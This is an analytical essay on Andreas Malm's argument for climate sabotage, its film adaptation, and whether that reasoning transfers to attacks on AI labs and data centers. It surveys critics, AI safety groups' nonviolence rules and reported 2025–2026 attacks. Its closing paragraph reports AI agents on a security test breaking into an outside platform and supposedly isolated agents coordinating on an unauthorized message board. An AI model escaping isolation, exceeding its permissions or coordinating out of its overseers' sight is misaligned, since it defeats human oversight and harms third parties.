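# Andreas Malm's "How to Blow Up a Pipeline" and whether its argument transfers to AI

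## What Malm argues, and what the film made of it

Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) is a short polemic about the climate movement's tactics. Malm, then a lecturer in human ecology at Lund University in Sweden, thinks the movement should add sabotage to its marches, strikes and blockades. Sabotage here means deliberate damage to property that is meant to stop or deter an activity, but not to hurt people. A 2022 film of the same name turned the essay into a thriller. Since 2023, commentators, activists and critics have asked whether the same reasoning would justify attacks on the laboratories and data centers behind advanced AI, which some researchers fear could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Almost everyone in the AI safety movement who has answered says no. Whether they can reject AI sabotage while accepting Malm's argument depends on the conditions under which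 his argument holds.

Malm writes as a Marxist and a climate activist. In 1995 he and other activists chained themselves to the gates of the first UN climate summit, in Berlin, but the delegates left by a back door. He told the magazine *Bookforum* that he spent the first half of 2018 studying ancient Egypt, then dropped it in "total despair mode" to work on climate. The book began as a complaint that there was too little activism of any kind. But then Greta Thunberg's school strike spread until about 1.5 million young people walked out on a single day in March 2019, the British group Extinction Rebellion occupied squares and bridges in London, and protest camps multiplied around German coal mines. Because his complaint no longer held, Malm wrote instead about his frustration with the new movement's strict nonviolence. He finished the manuscript just before the pandemic, and Verso published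 it in January 2021.

Despite its title, the book gives no instructions for explosives or for attacking pipelines. In the closest passage, Malm recalls a 2007 campaign in which he and others let down the tyres of SUVs in Stockholm, and he repeats some of the advice the group gave to imitators. The columnist Ezra Klein suggested that *Why to Blow Up a Pipeline* would have been a more accurate title.

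### The argument in five steps

Malm does not number his premises. Put in order, they are these:

1. Fossil fuels are doing grave harm now, and the harm grows with each new installation.
2. Decades of lawful and peaceful protest have not stopped investment in them.
3. Disabling the devices that emit carbon dioxide stops some emissions and, above all, deters new investment.
4. Destroying property is violence, but it differs in kind from violence against people. The difference nearly disappears when the property is something people need in order to live.
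5. A militant wing can help a movement's moderates.

Malm's example of the harm in step 1 is Hurricane Maria, which in September 2017 wrecked or badly damaged most of the houses on Dominica, an island whose own emissions are negligible. It then killed between 3,000 and 6,000 people in Puerto Rico, by independent estimates, against an official count of 64. His claim that the harm is growing rests on "committed emissions", the carbon dioxide that a plant will release if it runs for its expected lifetime, which is around forty years and often longer for coal. Dan Tong and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2019 that the power plants already running would take the world past 1.5°C of warming, and that adding the proposed ones would nearly use up the emissions allowed for 2°C. Malm's endnotes mention a paper that disputes a similar estimate from 2018, so the exact figures are open to argument.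 But he needs only the weaker point that damage accumulates and every plant adds to it.

Step 2 is a claim about totals. Annual emissions rose by some 60 per cent in the quarter century after the Berlin summit, and in 2018 two thirds of the money invested in generating energy still went to oil, gas and coal. Malm credits the German camps with pushing the government towards a date for leaving coal, and while he was writing, the Swedish government turned down a gas terminal that he had helped to blockade. But he calls these small wins, and says the movement had made "no dent" in the overall curves.

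He also accepts a version of the last-resort condition, the rule that force is justified only after lawful and peaceful means have failed. He writes that nonviolent mass mobilisation should come first "where possible" and militant action last, but he thinks the climate movement has been patient for long enough.

The argument depends most on step 3. Tong's team considered limiting warming to 1.5°C still technically possible if the world banned all new emitting devices and retired many old ones early. Malm sees no chance of governments doing that unprompted, and proposes that activists begin enforcing the ban themselves. The mechanism is mainly financial. Investors build power plants expecting decades of income, and if saboteurs keep wrecking plants of a certain kind, the expected return falls and some of the money goes elsewhere. So activists would not have to disable every new device, "only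 enough to credibly communicate the risk". They would have to choose targets strictly, because random damage would not discourage any particular kind of investment.

Sabotage also has a political purpose. Malm thinks no government dares to write off that much private capital, and that sabotage would show that the property is not sacred. He calls the idea that sabotage could solve the crisis alone a "pipe dream", and thinks nobody will force the transition through if states don't.

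Malm's evidence for the deterrent is thin. He half admits this, acknowledging that nobody had yet run such a campaign for the climate, so nobody could know that it would work. His closest case is his own tyre campaign, which hit more than 1,500 vehicles across Sweden in the second half of 2007. Sales of Volvo's SUVs there fell by 27 per cent over the same months, and the activists "took some of the credit". He offers no evidence to separate the campaign's effect from other influences on the car market.

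On step 4, Malm argues that anyone who uses force to break something against its owner's wishes commits violence. Many of his allies reject this. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, two Catholic activists who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and its construction equipment in 2016 and 2017, insisted that they had done nothing violent, since they had hurt no one. Malm admires them, but he says a movement that denied such acts were violent would fail to persuade the public, which thinks they are.

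Malm accepts that destroying property is violence, but considers it a different kind from violence against people, because "one cannot treat a car cruelly or make it cry". The owner is harmed only indirectly, through the loss. He cites Martin Luther King on the riots of 1967: "A life is sacred. Property is intended to serve life". He makes an exception for property that people need to live. Poisoning someone's groundwater, or burning a family's last olive grove, "would come close to a stab in the heart". He puts the superyacht at the opposite end of the scale.

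Malm counts sabotage as violence, so he accepts that it needs justification. He writes that even a revolutionary Marxist should regard destroying property as wrong on the face of it, and that only very pressing circumstances can outweigh that. He borrows tests from the political theorist William Smith, who would allow direct action against practices that threaten serious and irreversible harm, where milder tactics have failed and, ideally, where the wrongdoers are flouting some agreed charter. Smith adds that such action must be constrained, proportionate and discriminating.

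Malm defines terrorism as the indiscriminate killing of civilians to spread fear, a definition that excludes sabotage. He thinks terrorism by climate activists would be "catastrophic" for the movement, and that unintended deaths could be too. In a passage about keeping public support, he says assassinating a coal executive would be "a very bad idea indeed", though elsewhere he treats killing as wrong in itself and not only as bad tactics.

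### The quarrel with pacifism

Step 5 rests on history, and Malm reaches it by arguing with pacifists. He separates two positions that activists often treat as one. The first is moral pacifism, the view that violence is always wrong, whatever it would prevent. His counterexample is Mohammed Rafiq, a 65-year-old worshipper who in August 2019 threw himself on a gunman in a mosque near Oslo and held him down until the police came. A strict moral pacifist has to say that Rafiq did wrong, and one who makes an exception for him is no longer a pacifist and disagrees with everybody else only about which cases justify force.

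Strategic pacifism, the view that movements should stay nonviolent because nonviolence works better, is harder to dismiss. Its adherents in the climate movement include Extinction Rebellion and the American writer and organiser Bill McKibben. They cite the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared more than 300 campaigns, mostly against dictators and occupiers, and found the nonviolent ones twice as likely to succeed. They also cite famous precedents. Malm disputes how Chenoweth and Stephan sorted their cases, but he spends more pages on the precedents, which he thinks his opponents have sanitised.

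Malm grants that the American civil rights movement is a better case for the pacifists than most. The bus boycott, the sit-ins and the marches broke segregation in the South, and they worked better than guerrilla war would have. But the protesters often had armed protection. Black communities in the rural South guarded the movement's houses at night and escorted its organisers by day. A journalist visiting King at home after a bombing was about to sit down when someone warned him of the loaded guns on the armchair. "Just for self-defence", King explained. On Malm's reading, most of these people treated nonviolence as a tactic and used it where it worked.

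Malm also draws on the 1963 campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, which began with sit-ins and arrests and ended in a riot after two bombings by white supremacists. King warned from jail that if nonviolent protest remained blocked, millions would turn to black nationalism. Advisers also told President Kennedy that without quick concessions, black Americans would look to less cautious leaders, above all Malcolm X. The Civil Rights Act followed in 1964. Following the sociologist Herbert Haines, Malm argues that the threat of something worse made King the leader to negotiate with. Haines's study of the period is the classic account of the radical flank effect, which is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's militant wing has on the support and success of its moderates.

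The example supports step 5 much better than step 3. The armed guards were protecting people, and the rioters had no plan to make segregation a bad investment. Malm sees a similar gap in his other favourite precedent, the British suffragettes. The windows they broke had little to do with the vote, he notes, whereas "the machines of the fossil economy *are* the problem". He means this as a point in favour of climate sabotage, but it also leaves him without a close precedent for it.

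Malm concedes that the effect can also be harmful, and that with stakes this high the harm could be ruinous. He therefore thinks militants should stop if they bring too much retaliation or embarrassment on everyone else. But it is hard for militants to tell when they have reached that point. Moderates gain respectability from the contrast only if they denounce the militants, so militants should expect condemnation and even hope for it. Yet that condemnation is also the best sign they will get that they are harming the movement. Malm calls this a genuine dilemma and does not solve it.

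### Whose emissions, and why nobody had acted

Despite the book's title, Malm directs much of his anger at yachts, private jets and SUVs. He uses a distinction between luxury and subsistence emissions that goes back to the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain in 1991 and was later developed by the philosopher Henry Shue. Luxury emissions come from consumption that the rich could give up without losing anything they need. Subsistence emissions come from people trying to live, such as methane from a farmer's rice paddy or carbon dioxide from coal burned for cooking. A molecule warms the planet equally in both cases, but the emissions differ morally. Shue's rule was that even in an emergency one pawns the jewellery before the blankets, which here means cutting luxury emissions first.

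Malm says luxury emissions need not make up most of the total to matter, because they make everyone else less willing to cut their own. By one estimate he cites, the world's 300 superyachts emit as much carbon dioxide in a year as the ten million inhabitants of Burundi. He asks how a society that cannot get rid of those emissions could ever get to zero. Governments tend to start with poorer people's emissions instead. Emmanuel Macron's 2018 fuel tax weighed five times more heavily on the poorest tenth of French people than on the richest, and it set off the yellow vest revolt.

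Activists can make the same mistake. In October 2019, members of Extinction Rebellion climbed onto a London Underground train in the morning rush, stranding commuters. Malm calls this the stupidest thing the climate movement in the rich countries had ever done. His preference for luxury targets puts step 4 into practice by keeping sabotage far from what people need to live.

If all this is right, someone should have acted on it long ago. Malm opens the book with that puzzle, which he takes from the novelist John Lanchester. In the London Review of Books in March 2007, Lanchester called it "strange and striking" that climate activists had committed no acts of terrorism, a term he used loosely enough to include scratching cars. He observed that people felt as strongly about the climate as about animal rights, and that the targets of their anger were on every street. He wondered whether activists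 were too nice and too educated, or whether even those who cared most could not quite bring themselves to believe in the danger. On the second guess, restraint is evidence of weak belief, and some have since suspected the same of people who say they fear AI.

Malm calls the puzzle "Lanchester's paradox" and adds that militants in South Africa, Nigeria, Palestine and elsewhere had attacked fossil fuel infrastructure for decades over apartheid, occupation or local pollution, but almost never over the climate. He blames this on the decline of revolutionary politics and a failure to treat warming as a political conflict with identifiable opponents. James Butler, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books (2021), suggested a simpler reason for the years when Lanchester was writing, which was that people had little appetite after 2001 for discussing the merits of terrorism.

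A third answer, in Malm's last chapter, somewhat weakens his case, because by his own account sabotage is useless as a way to start a movement. Radical environmental and animal rights groups such as Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front did practise sabotage, and one scholar counted about 27,100 actions between 1973 and 2010. Those actions caused four deaths, all committed by people who belonged to no group. Malm cites this record as strong evidence that saboteurs can avoid killing. But he also concludes that the campaigns "achieved little if anything", because no mass movement stood behind them, and that the climate movement took off partly because it had no ties to them.

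In the rest of that chapter, Malm argues against fatalists, chiefly the essayist Roy Scranton and the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who hold that it is too late to prevent catastrophe. He replies that there is no point at which it becomes too late. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so every gigaton avoided reduces the damage, whether warming is below 2°C or already above it. Drawing on the philosopher Catriona McKinnon, he adds that fatalists treat the improbable as impossible, and that the more often they say catastrophe can't be prevented, the closer that comes to being true.

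Malm then argues that resistance would be justified even if it really were too late. He rejects the condition in just war theory that resistance is justified only if it is likely to succeed, and he cites the fighters of the Warsaw ghetto, who knew they would lose. Anyone who accepts this argument for the climate no longer needs the claims about deterrence and moderates in steps 3 and 5. It is the only place in the book where sabotage needs no prospect of working, and Malm reserves it for a worst case that he hopes will never come. His case for acting now does depend on results, or he would not ask militants to stop when they were doing harm.

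### The film

Daniel Goldhaber directed the film and wrote it with Ariela Barer, who also stars, and Jordan Sjol. It premiered in Toronto in September 2022 and opened in American cinemas in April 2023. Malm's book has no plot, so the writers invented eight young people who set out to sabotage an oil pipeline in West Texas, and gave them different reasons for being there. Xochitl's mother died in a heat wave, and Xochitl has lost patience with a campus divestment campaign. Her friend Theo is dying of a cancer caused by refinery pollution. Theo's girlfriend Alisha joins them but doubts the whole idea. Dwayne, a Texan with a pregnant wife, wants revenge on the oil company that took his family's land through eminent domain, the legal power to force a sale. Michael comes from a reservation in North Dakota, and Shawn is a film student from the divestment campaign. Rowan and Logan, a couple, seem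 to have joined for the adventure until Rowan turns out to be informing for the FBI, with Xochitl's knowledge.

These motives change the argument. Malm's victims are mostly poor people far away from the emitters, and people not yet born. In the film, several of the saboteurs are victims themselves, which makes it much easier to present the sabotage as self-defence, as the filmmakers do. Theo's illness perhaps helps their case more than it should, because it comes from local pollution and would be just as unjust if the planet were not warming. The characters also hope to push up the world price of oil. That cost would fall on everyone who buys fuel, much like the Macron tax that Malm condemns. The closing scene, in which three masked imitators go after a yacht in Miami, is closer to the book.

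Goldhaber came to the book feeling politically and creatively helpless. The team hurried the film from conception to premiere in 19 months because they wanted it to be part of a current debate. They interviewed climate activists and pipeline experts, drew on the prosecution of Reznicek and Montoya, and based Theo partly on a friend with leukaemia who had grown up near a chemical plant. Malm hoped the film would start a conversation among more people than would ever read him, and said he did not expect it to inspire direct imitation.

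The film earned only about a million dollars at the box office, but most critics liked it. Rotten Tomatoes counted 94 per cent of 159 reviews as favourable. In the *New York Times*, Peter C. Baker called it a "cultural landmark" for its sympathy with its saboteurs, while Ben Kenigsberg complained in the same paper that it avoided grappling with their beliefs. On the right, Jesse Kline of Canada's *National Post* accused the filmmakers of normalising terrorism and asked how critics would have received a film called *How to Fly Planes Into a Building*.

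The book had divided reviewers along other lines, and some of its harshest critics were on the left. Chris Maisano in *Jacobin* doubted that anyone who starts by attacking property can be sure of stopping there. James Wilt in *Canadian Dimension* accused Malm of ignoring the backlash, which is not quite fair, because Malm does discuss repression, though mostly to say that past movements suffered worse. The Tyre Extinguishers, who began letting down SUV tyres in March 2022 and later spread to 17 countries, say the book inspired them.

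In October 2021, a police intelligence-sharing centre in Fort Worth, Texas, sent a bulletin about the book to colleagues across the country, though the centre said it knew of no related threat. When the film opened, 23 federal and state agencies issued a total of 35 warnings. FBI documents obtained by *Rolling Stone* show that officials worried the film might inspire attacks on energy infrastructure.

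## Who has applied the argument to AI, and who has rejected it

The agencies that sent out warnings about the film were thinking of pipelines and power grids, and Malm's name rarely comes up in the argument over AI. Activists, critics and security analysts have reasoned about attacks on AI companies in ways that resemble his, but nearly all of them seem to have done so without drawing on his work. The clearest exception is HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a history of anti-technology militancy in a homeland security journal, which treats the book as a warning sign. Malm himself seems not to have joined the argument. The introduction to Bernardo Jurema's 2025 interview with him, *Uncompromising Resistance*, lists Colombia, geoengineering, Palestine and the Frankfurt School among the topics, but not AI.

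### A proposal from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Afterwards, someone asked on an online forum for effective altruists why nobody was taking direct action to win that pause. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. The post listed nine possible tactics, mostly from the British climate movement, beginning with pickets and ending with sabotage of computing infrastructure "on the model of ecotage" (an old word for environmental sabotage).

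The note does not mention Malm, and its reasoning only partly matches his. In the note, disruption was supposed to bring publicity and outrage, which would put a moratorium on the political agenda and push governments to impose one. Malm also hopes for political effects, but the note contains nothing like his claim about deterring investors.

The replies were about pickets and blockades, and even those met with doubt. One respondent worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If many people separately consider blockading OpenAI, most may rightly conclude that it would do harm, by polarising the public or turning the company's engineers against safety work, but the few who misjudge it can still go ahead alone. When the author asked whether the same worry applied to protests at fossil fuel companies, the respondent thought not, because climate protests were already common, so one more was unlikely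 to set the tone for the others, and experts agreed about carbon dioxide. Even a clumsy climate policy also cuts some emissions, while a clumsy AI policy might achieve nothing.

Others who wanted to copy climate activists recommended much milder tactics than sabotage. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who in 2023 recommended "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

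### The consistency challenge

In the blog post *Terrorism is bad actually*, nablatheta says that the people who suggest bombing data centers are always people who already dislike the AI safety movement. Their argument, which can be called the consistency challenge, is that anyone who truly believed AI was about to kill everyone would use violence to stop it, so the movement's restraint shows that its members don't believe their own warnings. This has the same form as Lanchester's puzzle about climate activists. But Lanchester took the danger seriously and wondered what was holding people back, whereas these critics use the restraint to discredit the people who give the warnings.

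*AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* uses the argument to criticize the movement that fears extinction from AI. The newsletter The Dossier published it in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Its writer asks what moral framework would let people who expect extinction stop at "strongly worded op-eds". The writer says many in the movement are utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, and that for a utilitarian a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. On this view, expecting extinction sets no limit on what people may do, and violence will follow once they decide that petitions and democratic politics have failed. The writer accepts that the movement's condemnations of violence sound sincere, but thinks they contradict its premises.

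Together, the two versions fault the movement whatever its members do. One treats peaceful members as insincere, and the other treats violence by any member as a sign that the belief itself is dangerous. Both also need the premise that violence would work, but neither supplies it. However large a harm is, a utilitarian has no reason to do something terrible that wouldn't reduce it. Step 3 of Malm's case for climate sabotage supplies the premise with a claim about deterring investors. The Dossier offers no equivalent for AI.

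The challenge also applies to the heads of the leading AI labs, who have themselves said that AI could cause human extinction, though its users didn't have them in mind. *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) approvingly quotes a writer who takes the lab heads at their word and concludes that force against AI "would be a rational action" and that the industry, rather than the safety researchers, should answer for it. The writer means to rebuke the executives, but the argument has the same flaw.

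### Replies from the AI safety movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky faces the challenge more often than most. He is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Time* in 2023, he proposed an international ban on developing it and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some critics have reported this as a call to bomb data centers. His fullest reply is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he wrote after the attack on Altman's home.

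Yudkowsky acknowledges that his ban would rest on force. He argues that where the law works, lawful force comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by learning and following the rules, which they can't do with private violence. A state would use the airstrike only as a last resort, if diplomacy failed to stop someone defying an established ban. He wants governments to announce the threat plainly so that they never have to carry it out.

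Yudkowsky and Malm both want a worldwide prohibition, and both would accept the destruction of property to enforce it, but they disagree about who may enforce it. Malm's saboteurs start enforcing a ban that governments have refused to adopt, and readers pressed Yudkowsky on exactly that case. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act". Another pointed to the English Parliament's war against Charles I as a case in which the state itself broke the rules.

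Yudkowsky's other reply is that private violence would fail. He asks his critics whether they would conclude that AI had been stopped for good if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters. He says he gets "blank stares". His co-author Nate Soares has relayed the same reply. Yudkowsky contrasts AI with coal, where blocking one power station leaves the world a little cooler a century later. He thinks stopping 5 per cent of AI research would make everyone die slightly later, rather than save 5 per cent of the people. Malm's argument relies on partial success being worth something, so if Yudkowsky is right, a large part of it does not transfer to AI.

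On this view, how strongly someone believes in the danger makes no difference. Yudkowsky writes that killing puppies won't cure a child's terminal cancer, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. One reader thought the comparison unfair, since an attacker presumably believes that AI executives, unlike puppies, have some influence on the outcome. Yudkowsky's historical example is better. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for an international regime against proliferation. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that their fear was sincere, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign that they weren't afraid.

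He adds that some people who want AI built faster have publicly taunted his side for not being violent, which he says they would not do if they expected violence to hurt them. This argument is weaker, because they may not expect anyone to listen.

Some people took the objection that violence "would not work" to mean that terrorism would be fine if it were practical. Yudkowsky denied this and referred them to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", in which he argues that people should keep to certain prohibitions even when their own reasoning tells them to break one, because human reasoning about power is easily corrupted. Others in the movement said that trying to murder Altman was evil for the ordinary reasons, but that those reasons were unlikely to persuade anyone already thinking about it, which explains the emphasis on results. As a result, much of the public case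 against violence depends on predictions, as strategic pacifism does in the climate movement.

Nablatheta argues that the moral and practical reasons against violence are connected. Everyone thinks their own cause is the most important one, and if they all resorted to violence, courts, elections and trade would stop working. Societies therefore punish people who break the peace, both with prison and by withdrawing sympathy from their cause, which is a large part of why terrorism fails. A reader replied that this might not persuade someone who thought international cooperation was hopeless and disaster was close, because many people see dignity in a doomed last stand. The reader was not recommending one, but thought that rejecting it required moral commitments beyond a worry about AI. Malm makes a similar appeal to doomed resistance in his last chapter.

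Most of these replies are about "violence" or "terrorism" in general, and the writers usually have attacks on people in mind. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways violence would backfire, and a commenter asked why it assumed the targets would be researchers rather than infrastructure. The post does warn that disrupting computing could cut off hospitals and emergency services that share it. But Malm's question is about property that nobody needs to survive, and few of the rejections address it separately.

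### PauseAI, Stop AI and the word "violence"

The two main protest groups have rules on whether their members may damage property. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers to break any law. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, describes its protests as people standing in one place and perhaps speaking a message.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter favoured civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out" for it. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices and gone to court for it. But Stop AI also counts property damage as violence and rules it out.

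Much of this came from the climate movement. Reichstadter had gone on hunger strike over the climate in Miami in 2022. Farahn Morgan (2026), who interviewed him and other activists for the magazine *UnHerd*, found that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI. Stop AI's members also like to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's research on nonviolent campaigns. The strict nonviolence that AI activists borrowed from climate activists is the position Malm wrote his book to attack.

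Both groups agree with Malm that sabotage is violence, but they conclude that it is forbidden, while he concludes that it needs a strong justification. Reznicek and Montoya, the pipeline saboteurs he admires, would have rejected the word "violence".

One AI safety advocate, who had personally warned AI companies about Kirchner in 2025, gives three reasons for the broad definition. Many people already use it, so a movement that damages property will look violent whatever it calls itself. Attacks on property can escalate, because the law commonly lets owners use force to defend what they own. They can also hurt people, especially if they involve fire. Malm agrees about public perception. The other two reasons are more of a problem for him, because his step 4 depends on separating property from people, and they suggest that this may be hard to do in practice.

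### Data centers and the new Luddites

Most grassroots opposition to AI is about data centers and jobs rather than extinction. People who live near planned data centers object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment from spring 2026, reports that Americans had stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of data centers in two years. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved one.

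Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doesn't support the industry, but he also doesn't think the fights over data centers are the whole answer. In *The Data Center Bankshot*, he calls them an "imperfect vessel" for the wider backlash and says energy use would not make his top ten worries about AI. He is referring to fights over contracts and planning decisions, not sabotage.

Brian Merchant comes closer to defending machine-breaking, at least in the past. His book *Blood in the Machine* is about the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed nearly a thousand knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, summarises his view. The Luddites were skilled workers with no institution to turn to, and the violence seems to have receded as regulation and welfare arrived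 in the following decades. Merchant thinks AI is at a comparable point, and he describes the industry lobbying against the laws that might give people some recourse. His account explains why people break machines, and he sees regulation as the remedy.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* argues from the same history that angry people will attack human beings instead of machines, because data centers are harder to break than looms were. It condemns such violence without reservation. The prediction is only partly right, because saboteurs in Europe have continued to attack infrastructure.

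Malm's reasoning fits these local grievances better than it fits existential risk. The harm is happening now, and each small success counts because a data center that never opens does not raise anyone's bills. But these opponents have also had the most success with lawful methods. They have recently voted out their councillors and held up billions of dollars of construction, so they would find it hard to claim that they had reached a last resort.

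### Warnings and attacks

Security analysts expected anti-AI violence before there had been much of it. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) reported a growing number of online threats to sabotage data centers, many of them from people worried about their livelihoods. HSToday later placed such threats in a history that includes the Earth Liberation Front and the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society.

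Malm appears in that history as "just one example of escalating rhetoric", next to a group that endorses assassination. It is hard to see what he has escalated, since the same article says that the Earth Liberation Front took care not to kill anyone, and Malm asks for no more violence than that. Mauro Lubrano, a researcher at the University of Bath, says in *War Against Technology* (2026) that anti-technology extremists regard technology as one connected system that threatens humanity and the planet, and attack infrastructure to hasten the end of technological civilisation. Malm, by contrast, isn't against technology and wants states to replace one energy system with another. Lubrano also warns against lumping peaceful critics of AI together with people who use violence, which he thinks would help the extremists recruit.

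The first serious alarm inside the AI safety movement came in November 2025. Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, quarrelled with colleagues over the wording of a protest message. The group's leader, Matthew Hall, says Kirchner punched him several times after Hall refused him access to the group's money, then told him that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner and alerted the police and several AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers reported threats to kill its staff. Stop AI's members told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat, and no attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing when RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) came out in May.

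Also in November 2025, anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in France. This is perhaps the closest of these incidents to what Malm defends, since the target was new and nobody depended on it yet. But their grievance was different. In the statement Lubrano describes, the arsonists accused the operator of complicity in surveillance and in the war in Gaza, and did not mention deterring investors.

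In January 2026 an arson attack cut off electricity to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in Berlin, some of them for nearly five days. The Volcano Group, an anarchist network, claimed responsibility and said it was targeting the fossil fuel economy and the energy demands of AI. The attack resembled what Malm defends in its stated aims and in targeting property, but it deprived people of heating and light in winter, and Malm would allow saboteurs to destroy luxuries long before such necessities. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the group apologised to poorer residents and later said it would have chosen a warmer season had it known the consequences. People claiming to be the group's original members disowned the attack. German federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, but the police had not identified anyone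 at the time of that report.

Malm does not treat every attack on a pipeline as climate activism. He told Exberliner that the explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines "had absolutely nothing to do with climate politics".

He does not defend attacks like those in the United States in April 2026, which targeted people or their homes. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. Four days later a 20-year-old from Texas, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where, according to the federal complaint, he threatened to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. Police booked him on suspicion of attempted murder and arson.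 No court had tested the allegations in either case when *Beyond Misuse* appeared. The Dossier also reported two arrests outside Altman's house that weekend, after someone allegedly fired a gun there, but gave no motive.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes PauseAI's response that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over two years, and the group said none explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody tells them to be violent.

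The criminal complaint suggests that the consistency challenge also influenced the suspect. It quotes him as writing that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and show that he was "fully sincere in my message". If he wrote that, he had accepted the challenge's premise that believers prove their sincerity by using violence.

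## Do the moral premises hold for AI?

The sincerity of people who fear AI does little to show that Malm's case for sabotage applies to AI, because his case also depends on claims about the world. Steps 1, 2 and 4 of his argument require that fossil fuels are doing grave harm, that peaceful protest has failed, and that property can be separated from the people who rely on it.

Philosophers have defended climate sabotage by appealing to its consequences, to fairness and to the right of defence, according to Arridge's overview, *Ecotage*. Malm often reasons from defence. In *The moral case for destroying fossil fuel infrastructure* (2021), he compared the fossil economy to a time bomb in someone's home, which the resident is "entitled to dismantle". The Nation's *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?* used the same image and called sabotage "morally necessary"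 if it were likely to cool the planet by even a few tenths of a degree. People disagree about whether AI poses such a threat.

### Measured harm and disputed harm

Malm can take the harm for granted. Scientists have measured the warming and settled its cause, and a new coal plant will certainly emit carbon dioxide if it runs. When the columnist George Monbiot objected that militants had better be confident of success, Malm (2023), in *In Defense of Sabotage*, replied that hardly any resistance in history began with such confidence. That reply defends acting without knowing whether the tactic will work, but Malm has never needed to defend acting without knowing whether the danger is real.

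Experts disagree widely about whether AI could destroy humanity. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. These are personal estimates of something nobody can measure, and opinions may have shifted since the survey.

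Normally, someone who thinks another person is dangerous has to go to the police or a court, where others can check the claim. Self-defence is an exception for threats so close that there is no time to do this, and so clear that a mistake is unlikely. Without those limits, people could use force on a guess against somebody who had threatened no one.

Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, loosens the rule somewhat for pollution. A direct causal link between an emission and a particular death would make a strong case for defensive sabotage. A raised risk would make a weaker case, provided that someone's rights were highly likely to be violated. Climate change fits the weaker case because much of the harm is decades away but close to certain. Extinction from AI might come sooner, but most of the surveyed researchers thought it unlikely.

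A utilitarian might answer that the possible loss is large enough to outweigh its low probability. Five per cent of eight billion lives is an expected loss of 400 million, so reducing that risk by one part in a million would save an expected 400 lives, which most people would value above a building. But sabotage might instead raise the risk by one part in a million, perhaps by driving research into secrecy, and the expected loss would then rise by 400 lives. Nobody can estimate the effects of sabotage precisely enough to know which would happen. With stakes this large, the calculation can be used to justify or reject almost any action, because the result depends on a made-up estimate of how the action changes the risk.

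Philosophers seem to have written very little about sabotaging AI. The nearest recent work may be Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents*, which discusses a proposal to let AI accidents happen and then use them to win a ban on advanced AI research. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary. Their own alternative is to let automation destroy jobs and then organise the angry workers, which they admit is also "ethically dubious". Breaking a machine is a smaller wrong than allowing a deadly accident, but a saboteur would still be betting that a ban will follow and that it is needed.

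The best reply is that the heads of the leading labs themselves warn of extinction, and that AI has started to behave dangerously. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

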